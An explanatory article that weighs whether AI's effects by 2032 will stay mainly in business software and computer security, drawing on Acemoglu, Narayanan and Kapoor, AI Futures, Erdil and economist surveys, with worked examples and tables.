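# Will AI progress by the early 2030s show up mainly in business software and computer security?

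## What is being forecast, and what the two sides assume

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what it will be able to do by some future date, how widely people will use it, and what will change as a result. Most forecasts now concern large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and code and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. So far these models have had their clearest effects on business software and computer security. Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress by the early 2030s will still show up mainly in these two areas.

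The *narrow forecast* is that AI's effects by the early 2030s will lie mainly in business software and computer security, with slow change elsewhere. The *broad forecast* is that by then AI will have changed many other kinds of work as well, and faster. Both are hard to prove wrong because "mainly" and "many" are vague, so this section uses a more specific test. A field counts as changed if most people in it routinely give AI tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and if its output, prices or headcount have clearly departed from their earlier trend. The test covers eight large fields outside software, clerical work and security: medicine, law, teaching, laboratory science, engineering, media, transport and construction. If three or more have changed by the end of 2032, the narrow forecast was wrong. If none or only one has, the broad forecast was wrong. Two would be inconclusive.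 The narrow forecast would also be wrong if AI changed little even in software and security. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but setting them now is better than deciding in 2032 what the forecasts meant.

### Why software and security came first

Business process software runs an organisation's routine work, such as accounts, orders, payroll, customer records and support. The people who maintain it write code, connect programs, move data between them and handle the cases the programs cannot. Computer security workers look for flaws that would let intruders in, fix them, check records of network activity for signs of a break-in, and attack their own employer's systems to test the defences. Criminals and foreign intelligence services do much of the same work without permission.

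AI advanced early in software and computer security for practical reasons. The work is already done on computers, so a model doesn't need to handle physical objects. Programmers have published enormous amounts of code, along with records of bugs and how they were fixed. Writing a payroll program, unlike prescribing medicine, doesn't require a licence, though auditors and privacy law constrain what a company may do with the payroll data.

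The most important reason for forecasting is that a computer can test many of the results. Developers train models partly on examples of human work and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Automatic tests can score code in seconds, and a computer can check whether an attack on a practice server got in. Tasks like these, whose results a computer can test automatically and quickly, are *checkable*. A lesson plan or a legal strategy needs a human reader, who is slow and expensive and may disagree with the next reader. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of imagined futures for British policymakers, uses software engineering and cybersecurity as its standard examples of "verifiable domains". The match is imperfect, since business software also handles work that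 has no automatic test, such as a conversation with an angry customer.

One of the two main ways researchers track progress is with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks on which they score and compare models. Benchmarks quickly become less useful because once models score near the ceiling, the test can no longer show much further improvement. On one well-known set of exam-style questions, scores rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent in 2024, close to the 90 percent or so that human experts reach, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND.

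A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. The evaluation group METR introduced the measure, mostly for software tasks. A 50 percent horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. A 50 percent success rate would be poor for work such as payroll. Forecasters on both sides use *extrapolation*, extending a measured trend beyond the last data point, but they disagree about which trend to extend and what it implies about other work.

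### Capability, use and effect

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish what a model can do (capability), who adopts it (use) and what then changes in output, jobs or harm (effect).

Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. About 9,500 are routine and take a clerk five minutes each. The other 500 have a problem, such as a missing order number or a disputed price, and take fifty minutes each. Together they take about 1,200 hours a month, which is the work of eight clerks. In 2026 a forecaster predicts that by 2031 AI will process 95 percent of invoices correctly, that most companies will have switched to it, and that the job of invoice clerk will have nearly vanished.

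Suppose that in 2031 AI does process the 9,500 routine invoices correctly. But the company's auditors want a person to approve each of those payments, which takes a minute, and the 500 awkward invoices still go to a clerk. About 575 hours of work remain, enough for four clerks. Suppose also that only a quarter of similar companies have switched, because the rest have supplier records that no program can use. Clerical hours on invoices would then have fallen by about 13 percent across all these companies. The forecaster would have been exactly right about capability but badly wrong about use and effect. The error can also run the other way. A model that gets only 80 percent of invoices right might be so cheap that most companies adopt it anyway, cut their staff and rely on suppliers to find the mistakes.

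Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction and point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The gap between capability and effect may be much shorter for cyberattacks than for office work, because a hospital has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures before a new capability changes much, while one criminal with a capable model can do damage the same week.

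The UK Government Office for Science scores each of its scenarios for 2030 from 1 to 5 on six axes. The 2026 edition separated labour displacement from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what happens to jobs. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Labour displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
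| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but quite different job losses. Augmented Growth has better models and wider use than Open Frontier, yet fewer people lose their jobs because humans stay involved in most tasks. In a fifth scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work.

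Slow Burn comes closest to the narrow forecast. AI writes nearly all code and beats experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, while legal, social and safety constraints limit what people let it do elsewhere. Job losses fall mostly on junior staff, especially in software, customer service and accountancy, and hardly touch health or education. The scenario is not official support for the narrow forecast, because the Office attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and arrives at this one by supposing that progress slows after 2028. Many office workers in Slow Burn also spend their days managing several AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), so it is doubtful that even this scenario shows AI progress mainly in business software and computer security.

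### Who makes the narrow forecast

No prominent forecaster seems to make the narrow forecast in full. Different people hold different parts of it.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and 2024 Nobel laureate, comes closest to this view. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* he expects AI to affect "a bunch of office jobs" that involve tasks like summarising data and recognising patterns, about 5 percent of the economy, while most companies carry on more or less as they do now. According to Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025), he gets that figure by starting with the roughly 20 percent of the economy that AI could automate or substantially boost, then removing the three quarters or so of those tasks that would not be profitable to hand over. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, as MIT Sloan summarises it, puts the resulting gain in US output at around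 1 percent over ten years.

Acemoglu's forecast is mostly about the use and effects of AI. *AI and the future of the job market* (Daniel, 2026) reports a radio interview in which he called recent models "pretty impressive" but added that much of the advance was "still in the lab". Digital Today reported in May 2026 that his view had changed little in two years. He does not single out computer security, and the office tasks in his forecast involve more than business software.

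Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that organisations take up new technology slowly, hold another part of this view. A Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs groups them with Acemoglu as "the patient". Government statisticians also expect gradual change. In the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), office and administrative jobs are projected to shrink by 4.0 percent between 2025 and 2035, while computer and mathematical jobs grow by 7.3 percent and total employment by 3.5 percent. Although the projection runs to 2035, a fall of a fifth in office employment by 2031 would already be strong evidence against it.

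### Two meanings of "modest"

Acemoglu expects a "nontrivial, but modest effect", and by "modest" he means that the gain is small. People also call a forecast modest when its author is careful about what the evidence allows. The two meanings are easy to confuse, which can make a low forecast seem careful by default.

Even a cautious forecasting method can predict progress well beyond business software. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* mostly extends progress on existing benchmarks, and it concludes that by 2030 AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians formalise sketches of proofs and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. A low forecast may instead come from a careless method, such as taking today's AI and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable. An earlier forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, warns that this tends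 to give a lower answer than extending the measured rate of progress.

On present evidence, a careful forecaster probably has to give a wide range. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, judge four paths plausible. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help. If it slows, AI can do well-defined tasks that take hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many professional tasks on a computer that take a person a month, and if it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people across cognitive work. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict which path AI would take. Someone who makes the narrow forecast has to explain why the upper half of that range is unlikely, or why progress that fast would not matter much by 2032, and either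 claim needs evidence just as a high forecast does.

### The three assumptions

The narrow forecast depends on an assumption about capability, one about organisations and one about AI research.

The narrow forecast assumes that capability gains will stay mostly in checkable tasks. Acemoglu's distinction between "easy to learn" and "hard to learn" tasks, reported by Business Today, gives a reason to expect this. He argues that real jobs involve tacit knowledge and a sense of context, and that a model that imitates human decision-makers will not get much better than they are. That seems a fair point about learning by imitation, but it applies much less where an automatic test can provide the score for reinforcement learning, because the model can then improve past its human examples. If the argument is right, gains will be uneven in the way the narrow forecast assumes.

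Forecasters who think present uses are a poor guide to later ones reject this assumption. In Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil observes that a 2016 list of what AI could and could not do left out programming and mathematics. The trend in time horizons counts against the narrow forecast only if the ability to complete long tasks carries over to work that no computer can check, because a model that can finish a month-long programming project is still programming.

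Supporters of the narrow forecast assume that organisations will adopt AI slowly. Economists call the spread of a technology through organisations *diffusion*, which includes the changes to work and rules that using the technology requires. In one scenario from the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, fitting AI into complex business processes "takes years, not months", because companies must customise it, review its security and train their staff. Advocates of rapid diffusion answer that sufficiently capable AI could do much of this work itself. Supporters of the narrow forecast also expect AI to have its effects in these same complex business processes, so they must assume that organisations will adopt it quickly for accounts and customer support but slowly for nearly everything else. That may be true, but a general observation that organisations are slow is not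 enough to show it.

The forecast assumes that AI will not greatly speed up its own development. People who reject this assumption expect *AI research automation*, the use of AI systems to improve AI systems, to produce years of progress in months. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasters of human-level AI disagree about similar questions: how far current methods can go, how fast the results will spread through the economy, and how fast AI will improve once it can do research.

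The three are not equally important. If organisations are slow enough, the narrow forecast could come true even with models that can do most office work, since hospitals, courts and schools would be making little use of them. If gains stay in checkable tasks, the speed of adoption elsewhere hardly matters, because there would be little to adopt. A critic therefore has to show that both assumptions are wrong, and faster AI research is the one development that might undermine both. Even then, a surge in capability in 2030 would leave organisations only about two years to respond before the end of 2032.

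## The case that change will be slow to spread beyond software

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that organisations will be slow to change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's transformative effects will take decades because it takes time to turn better models into products, and longer for people and institutions to adapt to them. Their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since their examples of normal technologies include ones as transformative as electricity and the internet.

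Narayanan and Kapoor do not predict that AI will matter only in software and security. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan described a technology "on the scale of the industrial revolution" and said that the jobs of the future would be radically different. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor place their expectations for jobs towards the more aggressive end of what economists expect. But when asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025. Their argument therefore supports the narrow forecast's assumption about organisations, but not the idea that software and security will remain special.

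### Four stages with separate speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to an economic effect into four stages. Invention produces new methods and more capable models, and innovation turns them into products. In early adoption, individuals learn what the products are good for. In adaptation, organisations, laws and professions change so that the products can be used fully. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage, a measure of it and some factors that limit its speed.

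| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and the last stretch of work needed to make a product useful |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
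| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the scheme with legal work. A new language model is an invention, a research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool. A model can pass the bar exam and still make a poor research tool, because legal work differs from answering exam questions and a single made-up case can ruin a brief. Once a good tool exists, lawyers have to learn when to trust it, firms that bill by the hour need another way to charge for work that takes minutes, and courts have to decide what they will accept.

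The need for safety slows innovation most where mistakes can do serious harm and developers can't simulate the real setting. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Developers also improved the cars by trial and error, but they could make each round only a little more ambitious than the last, and the process took over two decades.

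Factories' slow adaptation to electricity is a well-known historical parallel. Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email* retells the economist Paul David's history of it. The best way to use electric power was to put a small motor on each machine, but factory owners took decades to do this after practical generators became available. At first, many replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed little else.

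Many of these limits lie outside the models, so better models don't remove them. A better research tool, for example, doesn't change a law firm's billing system. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning even to AI that improves its own design, although they concede they are more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

History is less helpful on how long this should take. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that electricity took over thirty years to reach farm households after it had reached the cities. It finds AI spreading in a similar pattern but faster, partly because AI runs on existing computers and needs no special training. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a similar change would have to happen three times as fast to be complete by the end of 2032. That seems possible for simple use, since AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that the internet took about five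 to reach. It's much less clear that a hospital could be reorganised that quickly. Sarma and colleagues point out that the lack of economy-wide effects so far is consistent with slow integration, but also with the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which organisations spend years adjusting before the gains appear.

### What remains when AI writes the code

AI models are strongest at software engineering, and engineers have adopted them quickly, which seems to count against the view that change will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) hold that view, and they argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that software engineering supports it.

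Narayanan and Kapoor describe software engineers' work as a sandwich with three layers. Deciding means framing the problem, specifying what to build and planning it. Executing means designing and writing the program. Delivering means testing it, connecting it to other systems, maintaining it and being accountable for the result. Engineers move back and forth between the layers, and all three require a deep understanding of the code and the business. They say AI has compressed the executing layer and left the other two largely unchanged.

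Suppose a company wants its payroll program to calculate overtime in a new way. AI might write the code in minutes, but somebody still has to find out which employees the new rule covers and how it applies to someone who changes jobs mid-month. Somebody also has to check the first payments and handle complaints if employees are paid the wrong amount.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that reviewed earlier studies, in which the share of time developers spent coding ranged from 9 to 61 percent. If that share is *c*, and AI makes coding instant while everything else takes as long as before, each engineer's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). At 9 percent the factor is 1.1, which few people would notice. At 61 percent it is nearly 2.6, which would be a very large change for any profession. Recent evidence is closer to the bottom of the range. In one study they cite, AI agents led developers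 to write eight times as many lines of code but make only 30 percent more releases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that better models won't remove the other layers. Deciding what to build requires thinking about users, markets, the organisation's priorities and sometimes regulation. They expect AI to take over some of these decisions, but once every company can delegate a decision, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. They see no end to this process, because software also keeps getting more complex. On delivery, they say AI is now too unreliable for a team to release critical code that nobody fully understands, and that society can keep holding people accountable even if AI becomes reliable. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises a machine that does the heavy lifting.

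### Why other professions may be more cushioned

Narayanan and Kapoor find no good evidence that AI has caused mass layoffs of software engineers, although employment has grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. Few regulations restrict who may write software or how. They reason that if even this profession has avoided mass layoffs, most others are likely to be better protected, because they also involve complex decisions and accountability, and many have stricter rules.

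Radiology is Narayanan's favourite example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and doesn't attribute the projected growth to any particular skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

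Interviews with professionals also support the view that AI will spread slowly outside software. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), people who work in or study medicine and law describe uncertainty about who is liable when AI contributes to a bad decision. One says that judges may fear a mistake would become a "political liability" if they later ran for office. Participants also complain that AI tools fit badly into existing work, and they are more optimistic about uses where little can go wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants spread widely among developers within one to four years of release, but many other sectors face substantial obstacles. Small and medium-sized companies, which employ 60 percent of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and money to integrate AI.

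The inference from software has two problems. First, it concerns layoffs, but a field can change a great deal without them. If the same number of engineers, lawyers or architects produced twice as much at half the price, the narrow forecast would be hard to defend. Second, occupations differ in how much of the work is executing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that the US government counts programmers, who mostly execute, separately from software engineers, and that programming jobs have been shrinking since long before the current models. A commercial illustrator who works to a client's brief, or a translator of product manuals, may be closer to the programmer than to the engineer, and no licensing board protects either. Media is probably the least protected of the eight fields in the test.

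### Acemoglu's calculation

The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that AI's effects are much smaller in labour-market data than in experiments, probably because labour markets adjust slowly and companies need to reorganise production to get the full benefit.

Acemoglu's 2024 calculation assumes that AI will affect roughly 5 percent of the economy. Of every 100 dollars' worth of work, 20 dollars' worth is exposed to AI, and he expects 23 percent of that, or 4.60 dollars' worth, to be affected. Automating those tasks would save about 15 percent of their cost, or 69 cents. Productivity would therefore rise by about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The output figure in MIT Sloan's summary is higher, at around 1 percent, because it also includes the effect of the extra investment that would follow.

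Critics particularly dispute Acemoglu's figure of 23 percent for the share of exposed tasks that would be profitable to automate. He took it from research on computer vision, where companies often had to pay for a separate system for each task. A general language model might be much cheaper to apply. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, describes a rival estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on adoption and on this same share.

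The 23 percent can't account for the whole difference, though. Even if every exposed task were worth automating, Acemoglu's other two numbers would give only 3 percent over ten years, or 0.3 points a year. For a higher figure, AI would have to help with more than a fifth of all work or save more than 15 percent of the cost. Both of those numbers describe the AI of 2024, so they may well be more out of date than the 23 percent, which critics usually attack.

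A small total gain in productivity also doesn't show that every field will change slowly. Media is a small part of the economy, so AI could halve the cost of producing news and advertising without raising national productivity much.

### What economists expected for 2030

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median economist expected the US economy to grow by an average of 2.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029, barely faster than the 2.4 percent average of the previous five years. AI experts and superforecasters also predicted 2.5 percent.

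On average, these economists gave a 47 percent chance to "moderate" progress by the end of 2030, in which AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. They gave a further 14 percent chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of paralegals and clerical staff. Even when Karger and colleagues asked them to assume rapid progress, their median growth forecast rose only to 3.3 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for AI experts and superforecasters.

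The 3.3 percent growth figure covers 2025 to 2029, while the rapid scenario describes what AI can do by the end of 2030. The most capable systems might therefore arrive after the period ends, so the figure is a poor guide to what economists think such systems would do. Their forecast for 2045 to 2049 is a better guide, and it was still only 3.5 percent under rapid progress. The reason they gave most often for these modest forecasts was slow and uneven diffusion, with electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. The range was wide, with the median economist putting a 10 percent chance on growth above 5.5 percent for 2025 to 2029 under rapid progress.

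Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long run came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from how soon it would arrive. The assumption about organisations therefore matters more than the usual argument over AI timelines suggests. National growth, though, is a rough measure of whether particular professions have changed. The economists' jobs forecast is somewhat more direct. They expected white-collar work to make up 21.0 percent of the labour force in 2030, up from 20.4 percent in 2025. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse in office employment, but it doesn't rule out large changes in how people do the work.

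### Whether the boldest adopters set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about fifty uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published the main reply in 2025. It argued that the review covered only the most cautious users, while "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive".

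AI Futures used medicine as an example. To adopt software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a hospital had to hold meetings, sign a large contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can type it into a chatbot. AI Futures cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argued that this use had mostly bypassed the doctors' institutions. It also cited a survey in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

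Most of AI Futures' argument depends on adoption by AI companies, government and the military, so it doesn't require the average company to move quickly. AI companies know the tools best and face little regulation. AI Futures expect them to use AI to build much more capable systems, which could then help overcome obstacles elsewhere. AI Futures accept that industry has more barriers, especially where companies would need to build robots and refit factories.

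In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a model in a day, but how long they use it and what they use it for matter more. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot.

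The figures of 76 and 12 percent are so far apart that the two surveys must have reached different doctors or asked about different things, and both are too old to show what doctors do now. Neither figure would meet the test for a changed field, because a doctor who spends five minutes checking a plan with a chatbot hasn't given AI a task that would take a skilled person a day. AI Futures does show that people can start using AI without waiting for their institutions, which removes one of the usual reasons to expect delay.

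Competition and law probably determine whether bold adopters set the pace for everyone else. A software company that releases products twice as fast can take customers from its rivals until they copy it, and a publisher or advertising agency can do much the same. Letting AI prescribe without a doctor would usually be illegal, so a clinic could rarely use it to take many patients from rivals. The AI Futures argument therefore seems strong for software and media but weaker for medicine. Legal work is harder to classify, because a lawyer can use AI heavily in private as long as a person checks and signs the result. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody has good data on how often people use AI for high-stakes tasks with poor supervision, and call this one of the most critical gaps.

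### Whether people must keep deciding, or choose to

If AI can't decide what to do or take responsibility for the result, people will keep those parts of a job even as models improve. If people keep them by choice, some will hand them to AI instead, and competitors may have to do the same. The reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give mostly suggest that people keep them by choice.

*AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes a July 2026 interview in which Narayanan says that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough, and that people will keep the rest, including figuring out what to do next. He thinks we are unlikely to leave this to AI "because of unknown unknowns", which is a reason for caution and doesn't imply that AI couldn't do it. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) complains of never having heard why AI couldn't do any given thing that a person can,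 including managing other AIs. Companies could pay to record people's work and then train models on the recordings.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI will never be capable of judgment, but it doesn't show that a company would be wise to let AI make decisions whose risks the company can't foresee. Some part of deciding may also be impossible to automate, because the owners of a business have to say what they want from it. But that could take them a few hours, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds only if deciding remains a large part of many people's jobs.

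The need for accountability partly reflects limits on AI's capabilities. Teams check AI's code partly because AI makes mistakes, and that reason should weaken as models improve. This is hard to square with Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that such limits are not why deciding and delivering have resisted AI. But teams also check the code because laws, contracts and professional norms hold a person responsible for it, and better models don't change that.

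Even then, the amount of human work can shrink. In *Software Engineering*, the software engineer Swizec describes a bot that approves and merges 15 percent of his team's code changes, all low-risk, with no human oversight. His team is presumably still responsible if one of them breaks something. In the earlier invoice example, a person still had to approve every routine payment, but this took one minute instead of five. Even when a rule requires somebody to sign, they can spend much less time reading beforehand. Accountability may therefore protect people's jobs more than it prevents those jobs from changing.

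Regulation slows the spread of AI more where complying with it takes a long time. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, note that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, because of regulation and safety risks. They want to know whether testing can be made faster, and they criticise resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice as protecting the status quo for its own sake. So some of the people who make the best case for slow change want to remove some of its causes, and the forecast depends on how often legislatures, courts and professional bodies agree with them. Only six years remain before the end of 2032, which is not long for rewriting the rules of medicine or law, so existing rules may hold these fields back for the whole period even though people could change them.

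## The case that present uses are a poor guide to later ones

Slow organisations limit how much people use AI, but a forecaster also has to estimate what AI will be able to do. The narrow forecast assumes that AI will improve mostly at the kinds of work it already does well. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in March 2025 that such forecasts miss most of what is coming.

Erdil compares forecasts that extrapolate from what AI has done so far with forecasts that start from a task's inherent difficulty, judged by the brain's computing power, the available training data and the cost of scoring attempts. He thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does passably. For tasks it can't do at all, there is no useful trend to extend. Benchmark scores don't rise in straight lines, so if models scored 1 percent on a test of household repairs one year and 2 percent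 the next, it would be a mistake to conclude that a perfect score was 98 years away.

He also expects most of AI's later economic gains to come from tasks it can't yet do. That is very plausible in the long run, since even Acemoglu's calculation counts only about a fifth of work as exposed to AI. It is less certain for 2032, because organisations may still be adopting AI for that fifth.

### Three accounts of AI that dated quickly

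Erdil's earliest case is *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how easily computers could take over 702 occupations. Erdil quotes their statement that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer writing rules for each possible contingency. Deep learning soon made that wrong, because programs can now learn from examples instead. The quotation is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne, who on the next page describe computers spreading beyond rule-based work and later foresee algorithms that learn to write programs from large databases of code.

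The ranking of occupations in "The Future of Employment" (2013) has held up less well than the paper's written discussion. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne worked with a group of machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine measures of dexterity, creativity and social skill, and applied it to all 702 occupations. The model gave developers of application software a 4.2 percent chance of being automatable, mathematicians 4.7 percent, a group that included information security analysts 21 percent, and drivers of heavy trucks 79 percent.

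Ten years after ranking software engineers, scientists and journalists as at low risk of automation, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated automation. Yet they also suspected that language models were close to their upper limit, and wrote that these models compete with average human talent rather than with superstars. About two years later, Erdil described the models on an Epoch AI podcast as among the best competitive programmers in the world.

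Other critics accuse the 2013 paper of the opposite error. *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT* (Benanav, 2023) treats the 2013 paper's best-known figure, that 47 percent of jobs were at risk, as hype about automation that never came. Both criticisms can be right, because Frey and Osborne underestimated what AI would be able to do in software, while their readers overestimated how quickly exposed jobs would disappear.

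The second case is *Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. They described AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they defined as using data to fill in missing information. Erdil objects that this description fitted the systems of 2012 to 2019 and encouraged people to expect better versions of those systems. In an interview with Justified Posteriors, *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb concedes that he did not anticipate how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. Self-driving vehicles, one of the book's main examples, took much longer than he expected.

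A forecaster can be right about how AI works and still not know what it will be good for. The book's description of the technology has held up better than its examples. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024), in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, argue that tools that write and draw are still prediction engines, and a language model does work by predicting the next piece of text. Gans makes the same point in UX Magazine's *What AI as Cheap Prediction Means for Enterprise*, but adds that people hadn't anticipated these applications. Goldfarb says the book did include the idea that people find unexpected uses for anything that becomes cheap, as they did when cheap arithmetic led to digital music. He and his co-authors gave that idea too little attention.

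Erdil's third case is a table of AI's abilities in Ng (2016), *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now*, which left out programming and mathematics. Andrew Ng had led AI teams at Google and Baidu. His table also omits question answering, reading comprehension and image generation. But he was describing the AI of 2016, as his title makes clear, so the omissions are not failed predictions. His rule of thumb was closer to a forecast: AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. A manager who followed it would have considered AI for checking security video and spotting abusive posts, but not for programming. Ng did allow for a breakthrough to higher levels of intelligence, though he saw no clear path to one.

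### What three cases can show

Erdil picked these cases to illustrate his argument and doesn't count the forecasts that succeeded by extending current skills, so the cases can't show how often that method fails. Not all the errors were underestimates, since Goldfarb expected too much of self-driving cars. But the cases do show that well-informed people can leave the most important new uses off their lists. Those uses can also appear quickly. ChatGPT came out only four years after *Prediction Machines*, and the narrow forecast has six years left to run.

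The 2013 ranking is an awkward example for Erdil because Frey and Osborne produced it partly by asking what makes tasks intrinsically hard for machines, which is close to the method he prefers. They judged creativity to be a bottleneck, which helped put software developers near the safe end of the ranking. This method helps only if the forecaster judges a task's difficulty correctly.

Erdil has made this error himself. In the podcast he said that in November 2023 he had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and how quickly AI revenue would grow. He had thought a leading AI company might need ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. By 2025 he expected one to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

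### The brain as proof that a task can be done

Erdil reasons that because human brains can do the tasks AI can't, whatever a brain needs must be enough to do them. He estimates those needs and asks which of them AI developers can already meet.

| What is sufficient | Erdil's estimate | Basis | Available in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to do the task | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Activity of the brain's connections | Yes |
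| Computing to learn it | 10²⁴ operations | 10¹⁵ a second for about a billion seconds, or 30 years | Yes |
| Training data | What a person takes in over a lifetime | Human learning | Yes, for most tasks |
| A learning algorithm | Under 100 megabytes, and under 10⁴⁵ operations to find | The size of the genome, and physical limits on evolution | No |

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) explains that the first figure comes from multiplying the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections by how often they fire. Each fires between 1 and 100 times a second, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, and 10¹⁵ is the middle of that range.

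The learning algorithm has to be small because the genome is small. Storing the strength of every connection in a brain would take about 100 terabytes, roughly 250,000 times as much information as the whole genome holds. Genes therefore can't contain what an adult knows and can only specify how to build a brain and how it learns, so Erdil treats evolution as a long search for a good learning algorithm. He gets his ceiling of 10⁴⁵ operations from the thermodynamic limit on how much useful computation could have taken place during that search.

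He then has to guess how much computing developers will need to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. He puts the total they have used so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, which leaves 15 to 19 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below the ceiling. He assumes that the search is equally likely to succeed in each of them. If cumulative computing grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, it will cover three:

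3 ÷ 15 = 20 percent, or 3 ÷ 19 = 16 percent

Erdil says "around 20%", which matches the shorter range. He halves it because the model behind it may be wrong, to get a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true figure should be significantly higher because developers, unlike evolution, can make do with a worse algorithm by spending more on training and sharing that cost among all the copies of the trained AI.

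### How far the answer depends on the guesses

Small changes to the assumptions move the result a long way.

| Assumption | Orders of magnitude covered | Chance | Chance after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's shorter range | 3 of 15 | 20% | 10% |
| Erdil's longer range | 3 of 19 | 16% | 8% |
| Shorter range, ceiling of 10⁴⁰ | 3 of 10 | 30% | 15% |
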